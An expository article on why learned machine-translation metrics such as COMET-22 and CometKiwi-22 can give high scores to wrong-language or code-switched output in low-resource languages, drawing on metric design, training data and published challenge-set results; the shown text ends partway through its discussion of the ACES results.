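# How learned translation metrics miss code-switching and wrong-language output in low-resource languages

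## Background: translation metrics, low-resource languages and unwanted code-switching

A translation metric gives a translation a numerical score without a person reading it. Machine translation developers use metrics to compare systems, filter out bad training data and pick one translation out of many. Older metrics count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. Learned metrics, which spread from about 2020, are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. In languages with plenty of data, they usually match human opinion better than the older metrics do.

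Learned translation metrics can give a high score to a translation that switches into another language partway through, or that is entirely in the wrong language. The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, where translation models are trained on little text and metrics on few human ratings. In a 2025 experiment on English-to-Icelandic translation, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 translations favoured text largely in Chinese.

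### What goes into a metric and what comes out

The source is the text to translate. A candidate is a system's translation of it, and a reference is a human translation of it used for comparison. A segment is the unit that gets a score. At the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly competitions supply much of the field's test data, a segment was a single sentence until 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes segments of one or more paragraphs, around 100 words long. A sentence in the wrong language used to be a whole segment, but may now be a tenth of one.

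String-matching metrics compare the candidate with the reference by formula. BLEU, the oldest in common use, counts matching words and word sequences. The character-level metric chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, works on runs of characters instead. Let P (precision) be the share of the candidate's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and R (recall) the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate. Then

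$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

*Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes the standard version of chrF, in which β is 2, spaces are ignored, and P and R are averaged over sequences of one to six characters. This β gives recall more weight than precision. A candidate with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.56, while one with a precision of 0.5 and perfect recall scores 0.83. Omissions therefore lower the score more than additions do. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs.

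Serbian, which is written in two alphabets, shows how literal this matching is. Suppose the reference is "Добар дан." ("Good day.") and the candidate is "Dobar dan.", the same words in Latin letters. Without the space, each string has nine characters, and they share only the full stop, because computers store the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" as different characters. P and R are both 1/9 for single characters and zero for sequences of two to six characters. Averaged over the six lengths, each is 1/54, so a correct translation scores about 1.9 out of 100.

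chrF measures how many character sequences a translation shares with the reference. It therefore gives a low score to a correct translation written in a different alphabet, which seems absurd to anyone who reads both, and it also takes points from a good paraphrase in the right alphabet. But character matching makes chrF unlikely to give a high score to output in the wrong language. Chinese text, for example, shares almost no characters with an Icelandic reference, so it scores very low even if its meaning is correct.

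A learned metric takes the source, the candidate and, in some versions, the reference, and returns a number. COMET-22, a widely used metric from 2022, takes all three. The related CometKiwi-22 takes only the source and the candidate, which makes it a quality estimator, a learned metric that works without a reference. A quality estimator therefore lacks the only input certain to be in the target language (the language requested for the translation). Kocmi and colleagues note that CometKiwi-XL, a larger related metric from 2023, does not account for whether the target language is correct. If the source is English and the candidate is a fluent Chinese translation, neither input shows that the requested language was Icelandic.

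Quality estimators are still in demand because references are expensive. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in its 2026 translation task would have no human reference. A large language model can grade translations instead, and its prompt can name the target language. The WMT25 organisers named the language in their prompt because quality estimators are prone to giving high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Cohere's developers report in *North Small Translate* (2026) that two newer learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer track human evaluation well, and they used a language model as judge instead. Older metrics are still used, however, and WMT (2026) lists both COMET-22 and chrF among the baselines for its score-prediction task.

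### The human ratings behind the metrics

Learned metrics can only be as good as the human ratings they are trained on, and WMT has collected these ratings in several ways. In direct assessment, a rater scores each segment, typically from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each span of text that contains an error, grade the error as minor or major, and assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. The score is a weighted sum of these errors. Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. Raters mark minor and major errors without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the score more consistent. In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which the rater sees three systems' outputs at once.

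Skipping the categories saves time, but it makes wrong-language output harder to study. *In the Blind* (2026) counted 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the ratings that WMT released in 2026, and the category field was empty for every error. A rater who found a Chinese phrase in an Icelandic paragraph could mark it as a major error, but nothing in the data would distinguish it from a mistranslated verb.

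Raters also disagree with one another. Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for a language score the same set of outputs, then computed the correlation between pairs of raters. The correlation was 0.69 for English to Icelandic, 0.85 for English to Bhojpuri and 0.17 for English to Maasai. Scarce data cannot fully explain the low agreement, since English to Chinese, with 39 raters, reached only 0.23. Where agreement is that low, a metric's failure to match the ratings is weak evidence about the metric's quality.

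Researchers check a metric against human ratings at two levels. At segment level, they compare the metric's score with the human score for each segment. At system level, they average the scores over the whole test set to give each translation system one metric score and one human score, then check whether both scores rank the systems in the same order. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at system level, but older reference-based metrics beat them at segment level.

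Averaging also hides rare but severe errors. Suppose a system writes one segment in a hundred in the wrong language, and a metric gives that segment 80 points where a human gives 0. The system's average is then only 0.8 points too high, which may not change its rank. But when a program uses the metric to pick a translation of that segment, the full 80-point error affects the choice, and the program may well pick the wrong-language text.

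### Degrees of low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text for training translation models and few human ratings for training metrics. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, has tens of millions of speakers but much less text and far fewer ratings than Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) sorts 141 languages into resource classes from 0 to 5. The two poorest classes contain 82 of the languages, and the richest contains six.

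For Icelandic, the WMT25 organisers used learned metrics, as they did for larger languages. Translation quality still lagged, with the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 20 points out of 100 below the human reference. For Bhojpuri and for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the organisers used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the learned metrics were reliable for those languages.

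Human raters gave the top Bhojpuri entry an average score of 94.5 and the top Maasai entry 11.5. Scores from different groups of raters are not strictly comparable, and the Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another, but these problems are unlikely to explain an 83-point gap.

The effects of scarce data also show up in translation models. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured what share of that vocabulary a sample of text in each language used. In one small Qwen model, 3,000 Arabic segments used 2,469 of 151,669 tokens, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly every model, and translation scores were lower for language pairs that included them. The correlation between a language's share and its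 COMET-22 scores was between 0.47 and 0.72 for all but one of the models. COMET-22 is itself a learned metric, but BLEU and chrF++, which are not, gave consistent results.

### Wanted and unwanted mixing

Code-switching is a normal part of how people speak. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, define it as alternation between two or more languages within a single utterance or discourse, and cite estimates that 43% of the world's population is bilingual and a further 13% trilingual. The mixing follows patterns. In one influential account, a "matrix" language supplies the grammatical frame and the speaker inserts stretches of another language into it. Kang (2024), in *CoVoSwitch*, used this account to build test sentences with English as the frame, and fed them to translation systems as input. Mixed language can also be correct in a translation, for instance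 when a client asks for the blend of Hindi and English that people use online, or when a character in a novel switches to French.

Unwanted code-switching occurs when a translation model mixes another language into its output without being asked to. Wrong-language output is a translation entirely or almost entirely in a language other than the target language, including cases where the model copies the source.

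The amount of mixing in a translation cannot show whether the mixing is wanted, because that depends on the request. One common measure, the code-mixing index, is 1 minus the share of words that belong to the more frequent language. A sentence of seven Icelandic words and three English ones scores 0.3. If the request was for Icelandic, a translation entirely in Chinese still scores 0, the same as a flawless Icelandic one.

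Unwanted text in another language or script often has the right meaning. *OLA* (2026), a study of chatbots answering questions in mixed Korean and English, describes replies that still made sense even though Chinese or Cyrillic text appeared mid-sentence. At WMT25, some translations into Kannada contained characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and some translations into Marathi were partly or mostly Hindi. A metric that rewards matching meaning is less likely to penalize such text than to penalize gibberish.

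### Why models switch, and how often

Dedicated multilingual systems such as M2M-100 and NLLB-200 translate among 100 and 200 languages respectively, each with a single network. The user sets the target language with a tag, and all languages share the rest of the network. If the training data held few examples of the target language, the tag can be too weak to stop the system from switching to a language that had more training data. Researchers call this the off-target problem. Kang found it in both systems in 2024, with both ordinary and mixed input.

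When a large language model uses a language other than the one its prompt specifies, the error is called language confusion. The model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and sampling one of the most likely. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) used text chosen to provoke confusion in Qwen3-8B and examined the steps where the model could have sampled a token from another language. That token ranked first at 56.74% of these steps, so always choosing the most likely token would not have prevented the error there. A token in the correct language was among the top three at 99.29% of these steps.

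So the model could usually have continued in the right language but gave that continuation too little probability. If a program samples many translations of one source, some will therefore probably switch languages and others will not, and the user's result will depend on how the program chooses among them.

For a recent measured rate there is Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, who ran 12 openly available models on 66,000 segments in 22 language pairs. They tried three prompts, from a bare pair of language labels to an explicit order to output only the translation. Language identification software (fastText, which recognises the language of a text automatically) flagged outputs in the wrong language. Six of the models show the spread:

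| Model | Wrong-language output, bare prompt | Wrong-language output, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 11.65% | 0.37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.82% | 0.46% |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 2.05% | 0.58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.67% | 4.03% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.22% | 4.10% |
| T5Gemma XL | 25.41% | 14.23% |

With the strict prompt, eight of the 12 models had wrong-language rates below 1%. The high rates for the bare prompt probably overstate the problem, because an explanation in English can lead the software to label the whole output as English, and Gemma 3 added explanations to 97% of its outputs under that prompt. The strict-prompt rates may understate unwanted code-switching, because software that assigns one label to an entire output will miss a foreign phrase in the middle. They are also averages over 22 language pairs, several of them between large languages such as German and French.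 Most wrong-language outputs were in English or the source language.

The identification software also makes mistakes, especially in smaller languages. At WMT25, fastText labelled much of the Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but labelled the same text as Serbian after the organisers converted it to Cyrillic. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* tested another tool, GlotLID, on text of known origin in 201 languages, and it returned exactly the right language code 81.4% of the time.

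Counting any trace of an unwanted language avoids the single-label problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defines a code-switching ratio as the share of responses that contain any content in a given unwanted language, even a single word. *SASFT* (2025) looked for unwanted Chinese in this way, in responses to general prompts in six languages. It found Chinese in responses from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, more often in Thai and Arabic than in the other languages.

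### Metrics that choose translations

Rare errors matter more because metrics are used to choose translations as well as grade them. In best-of-N selection, a program generates N candidate translations of a source and keeps the one that a quality estimator scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the candidate that is, on average, most similar to the other candidates according to a metric. The metric may be learned or plain chrF, as in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024).

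Of the 36 teams at WMT25, eleven reported using MBR decoding and nine reported using quality estimation. These practices can cause metric interference, the distortion that arises when the metric used to choose translations or train systems, or a closely related one, is also used for evaluation. The organisers warned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the ranking was based on automatic scores and so might favour systems that had re-ranked their own output. For 2026, they decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores.

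## What the design and training of learned metrics predict

When a metric is used to choose translations, its choices depend only on its inputs and what it learned from its training ratings. Both are public for COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, so one can predict how the two metrics will treat text in the wrong language.

### One sentence through COMET-22

Suppose a system translates the source "The ferry leaves at noon." into Icelandic. The reference is "Ferjan fer á hádegi." and the candidate is "Ferjan leggur af stað á hádegi.", a good translation in slightly different words. COMET-22 turns each of the three texts into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

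The design comes from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*. An encoder, a neural network already trained on text in many languages, processes the source, the candidate and the reference separately. Each of its layers produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. The metric blends the layers with learned weights and then averages over the tokens, which leaves one vector per text: s for the source, h for the candidate and r for the reference. From these it builds a longer vector:

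$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

Semicolons mark parts joined end to end, ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position, and bars mean the absolute difference at each position. If h holds 0.8 at some position and r holds 0.7, the product there is 0.56 and the difference is 0.1. The differences should be mostly small for a good paraphrase and larger for a mistranslation.

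A small network then turns x into a score ŷ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error, where y is the human rating and N the number of rated segments:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

The source vector s enters only in combination with h. When Rei and colleagues added it on its own to one version of the metric, agreement with human judgments improved in only eight of 18 language pairs, and the average gain was 0.0009 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They left out the standalone vector because they believed the reference carries the most important information. The reference is also COMET-22's only clue to the target language, and an indirect one. No label identifies the reference as Icelandic, and no step checks that the candidate is in the same language.

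The name COMET-22 refers to both a competition entry and the model that most people download. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition entry, which combines this design with a second model that also marks wrong words. The downloaded model is the first part alone. Its encoder is XLM-R, according to *COMET Metrics*, the documentation from Unbabel, the translation company behind both metrics.

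### The same sentence through CometKiwi-22

CometKiwi-22 has no reference to compare with. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, join the candidate and the source into one sequence and pass it through the encoder together. The vector for "hádegi" can therefore depend on the word "noon", whereas COMET-22 compares the texts only after it has boiled each one down to a single vector. The metric blends the encoder's layers, numbered 0 to L, as follows:

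$$H_{\text{mix}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\beta_\ell H_\ell$$

Here H_ℓ holds the vectors from layer ℓ, and λ and the β weights are learned. The β weights add up to 1 and can be exactly zero, so unhelpful layers drop out. The metric takes the blended vector of a special token at the start of the sequence, which stands for the whole input, and a two-layer network converts it into the score. For one segment the loss is

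$$L_{\text{sent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\hat{y})^2$$

Some versions add a second loss for labelling each translated word as right or wrong, and train on a weighted sum of the two.

CometKiwi-22 normally refers to the single model that Unbabel released, which uses InfoXLM as its encoder. Rei and colleagues' competition entry for predicting direct-assessment scores combined three models built on InfoXLM, two on RemBERT and one on XLM-R. Accounts differ on which encoder CometKiwi-22 uses, perhaps because CometKiwi-XL uses XLM-R.

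### No input for the target language

According to the instructions for Unbabel's released model, *WMT22 COMETKiwi DA*, each input item has two fields, a source and a translation. The example batch contains an English-to-German pair, a Czech-to-Ukrainian pair and an English-to-Japanese pair, and no field names a language. If the user had asked for Icelandic and received that Japanese sentence, the model would get the same input and give the same score.

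More ratings could not repair this. With enough data, a model that minimises squared error approaches the average rating of all training items with the same input:

$$\hat{y}^*(s,t) = E[\,y \mid s,t\,]$$

where s is now the source text and t the translation. Suppose the training data contain many faithful Chinese translations of English sentences. In 99 cases out of 100 the request was for Chinese and the rater gave 0.9. In the remaining case the request was for Icelandic and the rater gave 0. The best available prediction is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, for all of them. Adding more wrong-language examples would lower the score, but it would lower it equally for people who wanted Chinese.

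The first prediction is therefore that CometKiwi-22 does not penalize a translation merely for being in the wrong language. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it "inherently incapable of distinguishing output languages". This is slightly too strong, because the network may well encode that a candidate is in Chinese, but not that Chinese is the wrong language.

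COMET-22 is better able to learn to penalize wrong-language output because it sees the reference. A Chinese candidate paired with an Icelandic reference is a different input from one paired with a Chinese reference, so enough rated mismatches could teach the metric to score them lower. Either metric could detect unwanted code-switching from the candidate alone, since a Chinese phrase in the middle of an Icelandic sentence is odd whichever language was requested, but whether they penalize it depends on their training.

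In 2022 the developers, Rei and colleagues, tried putting a language token before the source and the translation in the systems that label individual words. They did so because the share of wrong words differed so much between language pairs. With InfoXLM, the token raised average agreement with human labels from 0.363 to 0.377 on one group of pairs and lowered it from 0.316 to 0.303 on another. They did not describe any such token for the models that score whole sentences, and the team dropped it from the word-level systems a year later. The token would probably not have caught wrong-language output, because a model has no examples of a mismatch to learn from if the token always matches the text during training.

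### Why the wrong language can score well

The high score comes from the encoder's earlier training, not from the absence of a penalty alone. In that training, the encoder uses one set of weights to predict hidden words from the words around them in about a hundred languages. "Noon", "hádegi" and "中午" appear in similar contexts, so the encoder tends to give them similar vectors. It tends to do the same for whole sentences with the same meaning, a property called cross-lingual alignment. COMET depends on this alignment because the difference |h − s| would be a poor measure of quality if an English sentence and its translation had unrelated vectors.

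If the candidate is instead "渡轮中午出发。", a faithful Chinese translation of the ferry sentence, its vector lies near those of the English source and the Icelandic reference, as far as the alignment holds. CometKiwi-22 is even less likely to penalize this candidate. Every good translation in its training data was in a different language from its source, so it could not have learned to treat that difference as a fault.

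Evidence suggests that learned metrics carry what they learn from one language to another. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports how well CometKiwi-22 scored Hebrew-to-English translations, a pair for which it had no training ratings. The Spearman correlation with human scores, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.619. For English to German, where it had many ratings, the correlation was 0.413. The developers wanted this kind of transfer because nobody can pay for ratings in every language pair. However, it also lets a metric score a translation well for its meaning when the text is in a language the user didn't request.

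Rei and colleagues noted in 2020, citing earlier work, that the languages are "poorly aligned" in the encoder's space. This gives COMET-22 a modest safeguard, since a Chinese candidate should lie further from an Icelandic reference than an equally accurate Icelandic candidate does. CometKiwi-22 has no Icelandic text to compare the candidate with, so poor alignment could even favour Chinese. The encoder was trained on more Chinese than Icelandic, so it may have aligned Chinese more closely with English, and a correct Chinese translation may then lie closer to the source than a correct Icelandic one. This is an inference from the design, which does not show how large the effect would be.

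### What the ratings cover

Both metrics learned mainly from direct assessments collected at WMT. Published accounts differ on the years. Rei and colleagues report pretraining CometKiwi on the 2017 to 2019 ratings, which contain 657,000 samples in 24 language pairs. Unbabel's documentation gives 2017 to 2020 for both released models and adds the MLQE-PE dataset for CometKiwi-22. Lavie and colleagues give 2017 to 2019 plus MLQE-PE for both. These differences don't matter for Icelandic, which entered the WMT ratings only later.

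*COMET for Low-Resource Machine Translation Evaluation* (Falcão, Borg and colleagues, 2024) reports that COMET-22 was trained on about 900,000 segments in 32 language pairs. The median was 10,000 segments per pair, with 126,000 for Chinese to English and 4,000 for French to German.

MLQE-PE is a dataset of translations with human ratings and corrections, built for training quality estimators. For fine-tuning, Rei and colleagues list 26,000 rated segments from English to Marathi and 9,000 in each of seven other language pairs. Most of those seven are translations into English, and the only two from English are into German and Chinese. CometKiwi-22 therefore trained on thousands of rated Chinese translations of English sentences but no rated Icelandic ones, so for the ferry sentence it had more rated examples in the wrong language than in the right one.

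Before training, the developers adjust for strict and lenient raters by measuring each rating against that rater's own average and spread. They then rescale the results to between 0 and 1. According to Unbabel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a score near 1 means a high-quality translation and a score near 0 means one no better than chance.

These accounts don't report how often the rated translations were in the wrong language, so the frequency has to be inferred. Zouhar and colleagues describe the training data for learned metrics as usually valid translations. In 2025 Lavie and colleagues still listed incorrect output language among the "previously unseen problems" that arrived with large language models. Many of the systems that WMT raters judged before 2021 handled a single language pair, which gave them little opportunity to produce a third language. COMET-22 could in principle have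 learned to compare the candidate's language with the reference's, but it probably had very few wrong-language examples to learn from.

A metric can overrate a type of failure that is missing from the ratings, such as empty output. Zouhar and colleagues gave CometKiwi-22 blank lines as English translations of German sentences. Under the rating guidelines, a blank line should get 0 because it preserves none of the meaning, but the blanks averaged 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a real system and 0.447 for fluent English sentences picked at random. The blank line outscored the real translation for eight of 550 segments.

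### Telling good from bad in a thinly covered language

Second, a metric with too little relevant training data should do worse at ranking candidates that are all in the right language and mean about the same. To learn that a wrong case ending spoils an Icelandic sentence, for example, a metric needs rated sentences with wrong endings or enough transfer from related languages. Without either, its scores can still roughly reflect whether the meaning matches.

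The 2023 work on CometKiwi comes close to a controlled test of this. Rei and colleagues kept the InfoXLM encoder and retrained the metric with additional ratings, chiefly for translation from English into Indian languages. These are the Spearman correlations with human scores before and after:

| Direction | CometKiwi-22 | Retrained with added ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.394 | 0.505 |
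| English to Tamil | 0.549 | 0.641 |
| English to Gujarati | 0.577 | 0.661 |
| English to Telugu | 0.229 | 0.282 |
| English to Marathi | 0.625 | 0.661 |
| English to German | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Chinese to English | 0.476 | 0.448 |

The gains were largest for Hindi, Tamil and Gujarati, while German changed little and Chinese to English got slightly worse. Since the encoder was the same, the added ratings are the most likely cause. But Telugu stayed below 0.3, which could be due to problems with the metric, the raters or both.

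The encoder may also not cover a language. In its instructions for CometKiwi-22, Unbabel lists the languages that InfoXLM covers and warns that results for any others are unreliable. The list includes Icelandic but not Bhojpuri or Maasai, the two languages for which the WMT25 organisers fell back on chrF++.

Wrong-language output can more easily rank first when a metric barely distinguishes between translations in the correct language. If a good and a mediocre Icelandic translation get nearly the same score, a Chinese candidate that scores only slightly above the mediocre one can outrank both.

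### Score levels that follow the language pair

The average human score at WMT varies widely by translation direction. Zouhar and colleagues report averages of 0.51 for German to Czech and 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali in data up to 2023. Scores differ partly because systems are worse for some pairs and partly because some groups of raters are stricter. A metric trained on all the pairs together can reduce its training error by learning these averages, so its score for each translation partly reflects what is typical for the language pair.

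To test this, they retrained COMET-22 several times, each time removing either the lowest or the highest quarter of the ratings for one translation direction, and then scored the same test translations. When trained on all the ratings, the metric gave English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations the same average score, 0.770.

| Ratings removed | Score, English to German | Score, English to Chinese |
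|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest quarter, English to German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Highest quarter, English to German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Lowest quarter, English to Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest quarter, English to Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Dropping the lowest quarter of the German ratings raised the German score by 0.020, although the translations were unchanged. Removing poor Chinese ratings also raised the German score, by 0.013, but removing poor German ratings did not change the Chinese score. Zouhar and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these cross-language effects, and because there is only one figure per condition, some of the effect may be ordinary variation between training runs.

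A second experiment shows that a small change to the input can shift the average score. The team put the year of origin in front of each translation in the training data, where the average rating had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. They then scored the same test set repeatedly, changing only the year. The average score was 0.737 with the 2019 label and 0.749 with the 2021 label. The metric had learned to use the label as a hint about quality. A candidate's language is a much more conspicuous hint than a four-digit number, and it is already present in the text.

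The third prediction is therefore that translations of the same quality will get different scores in different language pairs. This does not affect the ranking when every candidate is in Icelandic, because the same shift applies to all of them. But if one candidate is in Chinese, CometKiwi-22 receives an English-to-Chinese pair and may score it at the level usual for that pair. Human scores averaged 0.775 for English to Chinese and 0.666 for English to Icelandic, so a metric that fully reproduced those averages would give the Chinese candidate an advantage of 0.109. The actual advantage is probably smaller, because the changes in the retraining test were around 0.02 and CometKiwi-22 had no Icelandic ratings from which to learn a low level.

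Lopsided ratings can also weaken a metric's ability to tell translations apart. Falcão and colleagues fine-tuned COMET-22 on about 10,000 ratings for each of four language pairs. For translation between English and Hausa, in both directions, nearly all the resulting metrics' scores fell between 0.0 and 0.2, where the training ratings had clustered. Scores for Icelandic, which had more evenly spread ratings, covered a wider range.

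### Where the design is a poor guide

A metric's architecture shows which information can affect the score, but not how much weight training gives that information. In 2022, Rei and colleagues planted errors in correct translations, such as wrong names, wrong numbers and deleted content, and found that CometKiwi, which uses no reference, was more robust than COMET-22, which uses one. They suggest that a metric with a reference relies on the words the reference and candidate share, so it can miss a small but serious change. The Icelandic reference may therefore protect COMET-22 less than its design suggests.

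The list of covered languages also does not reliably predict how well a metric will perform. COMET-22's encoder covers both Hausa and Icelandic, and its training data included no ratings for either. On test sets of 200 segments, Falcão and colleagues found a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.589 for English to Icelandic but only 0.190 for English to Hausa. They suggest that Icelandic benefits from being related to English. That cannot explain why an earlier COMET model reached correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, on a different measure, for Inuktitut, which is unrelated to English and absent from both the encoder and the ratings.

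The second prediction may therefore be too pessimistic for Icelandic. The first prediction, that CometKiwi-22 gives a Chinese translation the same score whichever language the user requested, is the most secure because it follows from the inputs alone. But we can't predict from the inputs how high that score is, or whether it is higher than the score of a mediocre Icelandic translation. Both depend on millions of learned weights, so they have to be tested on real translations.

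## Tests that replace a translation with wrong-language or mixed text

To test how a metric scores wrong-language text, researchers keep the source and reference fixed, replace the translation with text in another language, and compare the scores. If the new text is also a good translation, most of the difference in scores must come from its language.

Zouhar and colleagues ran such a test on COMET-22 in 2024. They took one system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of 2,075 English segments from the 2023 WMT data and scored each translation as if the user had asked for each of the other two languages. For comparison, they scored blank lines and fluent but unrelated sentences in the requested language.

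| Text scored | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Blank lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

The correct language has the highest average in every column, so the reference gives COMET-22 some protection, though how much depends on the languages. Russian text lost only 0.025 when Ukrainian was requested, about as much as the German score changed in the retraining test when a quarter of its ratings were removed.

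Even unrelated sentences score above 0.4, so the percentages here run from unrelated sentences (0%) to the correct translation (100%). Ukrainian text in place of Russian scores 86%, and Chinese text in place of Russian scores 19%. Russian text in place of Chinese scores 52%, although the two languages share neither a script nor much vocabulary. Nothing in the metric's design explains why this penalty is so much smaller than the one for Chinese in place of Russian.

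*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) keeps a good translation fixed, replaces either the source or the reference with a mismatched one, and compares the two drops in score. It finds that metrics that take both a source and a reference, such as COMET, are biased towards the reference. This bias is a weakness when the reference is ambiguous or wrong, but it probably helps COMET-22 penalize output in the wrong language.

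These averages don't show how often a wrong-language text outscores a correct translation of the same sentence, which is what matters when a program has to choose between them. Zouhar and colleagues also left out CometKiwi-22 because it has no reference translation with which to distinguish the languages.

### A correct translation against a wrong-language one

Researchers at the National Research Council Canada compared scores segment by segment and included CometKiwi-22. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, used ten English news segments, with German as the requested language. One human German translation served as the reference. The metrics then scored three other texts:

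- a second human translation into German, which is the correct candidate
- a human translation into Spanish, which is the wrong-language candidate
- a mix that the researchers made by hand, putting pieces of the second German translation into the Spanish one.

One of the mixes begins "El año pasado, prognostizierte das Weltwirtschaftsforum que harían falta cinco Generationen". The main verb, its subject and the last word are German, and the rest is Spanish. A reader who knows both languages can follow it.

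For each metric, the researchers counted the segments in which one text scored at least as high as another. The first comparison, correct against mixed, tests whether the metric penalizes unwanted code-switching. Correct against Spanish tests whether it penalizes wrong-language output. Mixed against Spanish tests whether it gives any credit for getting part of the text into the right language. These are the results for eight of the 21 metrics, out of ten segments each:

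| Metric | Uses a reference | Correct ≥ mixed | Correct ≥ Spanish | Mixed ≥ Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| XCOMET | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | Yes | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| XCOMET-QE | No | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GEMBA-ESA | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |

CometKiwi-22 scored the Spanish text higher than the correct German one in six out of ten cases. Ten segments are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were a random sample, the true share of correct rankings could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But when both texts are good human translations, we would expect a result near one half from a metric that has no information about which language the user wanted.

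CometKiwi-22 takes only the source and the candidate as input, so its scores would have been the same if the request had been for Spanish, and its six errors would have counted as successes. The perfect 10 for MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE may also be weaker evidence than it looks. If that metric takes only the same two inputs, it would get all ten wrong, ties aside, with Spanish as the target language. A test with one target language cannot distinguish a metric that recognises the requested language from one that happens to score German higher.

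GEMBA-ESA, a prompted large language model, got full marks in all three comparisons, but ties count as successes, and it uses only a few distinct scores. In another part of the study, it gave both the Latin American and the European Spanish word a score of 100 in seven of eight pairs. It also occasionally gave its top score to an empty translation.

Knowles and colleagues ask whether modern metrics measure the quality of a translation into the target language, or only its quality as a translation into any language. The second description fits CometKiwi-22 better.

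### When the wrong-language text is the better translation

The ACES challenge set (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is far larger, with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. Each example is built around a particular error, but only 2,000 concern the wrong language. These cover six combinations, because Hindi is paired with Marathi, Spanish with Catalan, and Czech with Polish, and each language is used once as the requested language and once as the wrong one.

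Their two candidates differ in quality as well as language. The right-language candidate is a machine translation, while the wrong-language candidate is a human translation. For each metric they report

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where C is the number of examples in which the right-language candidate scores higher, and D is the number in which it scores the same or lower. A τ of 1 means that the metric is always right and −1 that it is always wrong. The share of correct rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

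Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with newer metrics in a second paper, also titled *ACES*. Some of the results:

| Metric | Uses a reference | τ | Right language scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.693 | 85% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.078 | 54% |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | −0.150 | 43% |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | −0.307 | 35% |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | −0.486 | 26% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | No | −0.537 | 23% |
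| MetricX-23-QE | No | −0.702 | 15% |

The ACES paper predicts that quality estimators will choose the human text, since the machine translation may contain errors. It adds that if both candidates were human translations, a quality estimator could not solve the task unless it could be told the target language. A strongly negative τ can therefore mean that a metric judges translations well but does not account for their language.

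The results for larger models fit this interpretation. CometKiwi-22 has a τ of −0.307, while its larger successors CometKiwi-XL and CometKiwi-XXL have −0.380 and −0.537. XCOMET falls from −0.367 at XL to −0.507 at XXL. If a larger model detects more of the flaws in the machine translation but still doesn't penalize the wrong language, it will score the wrong-language text higher more often.

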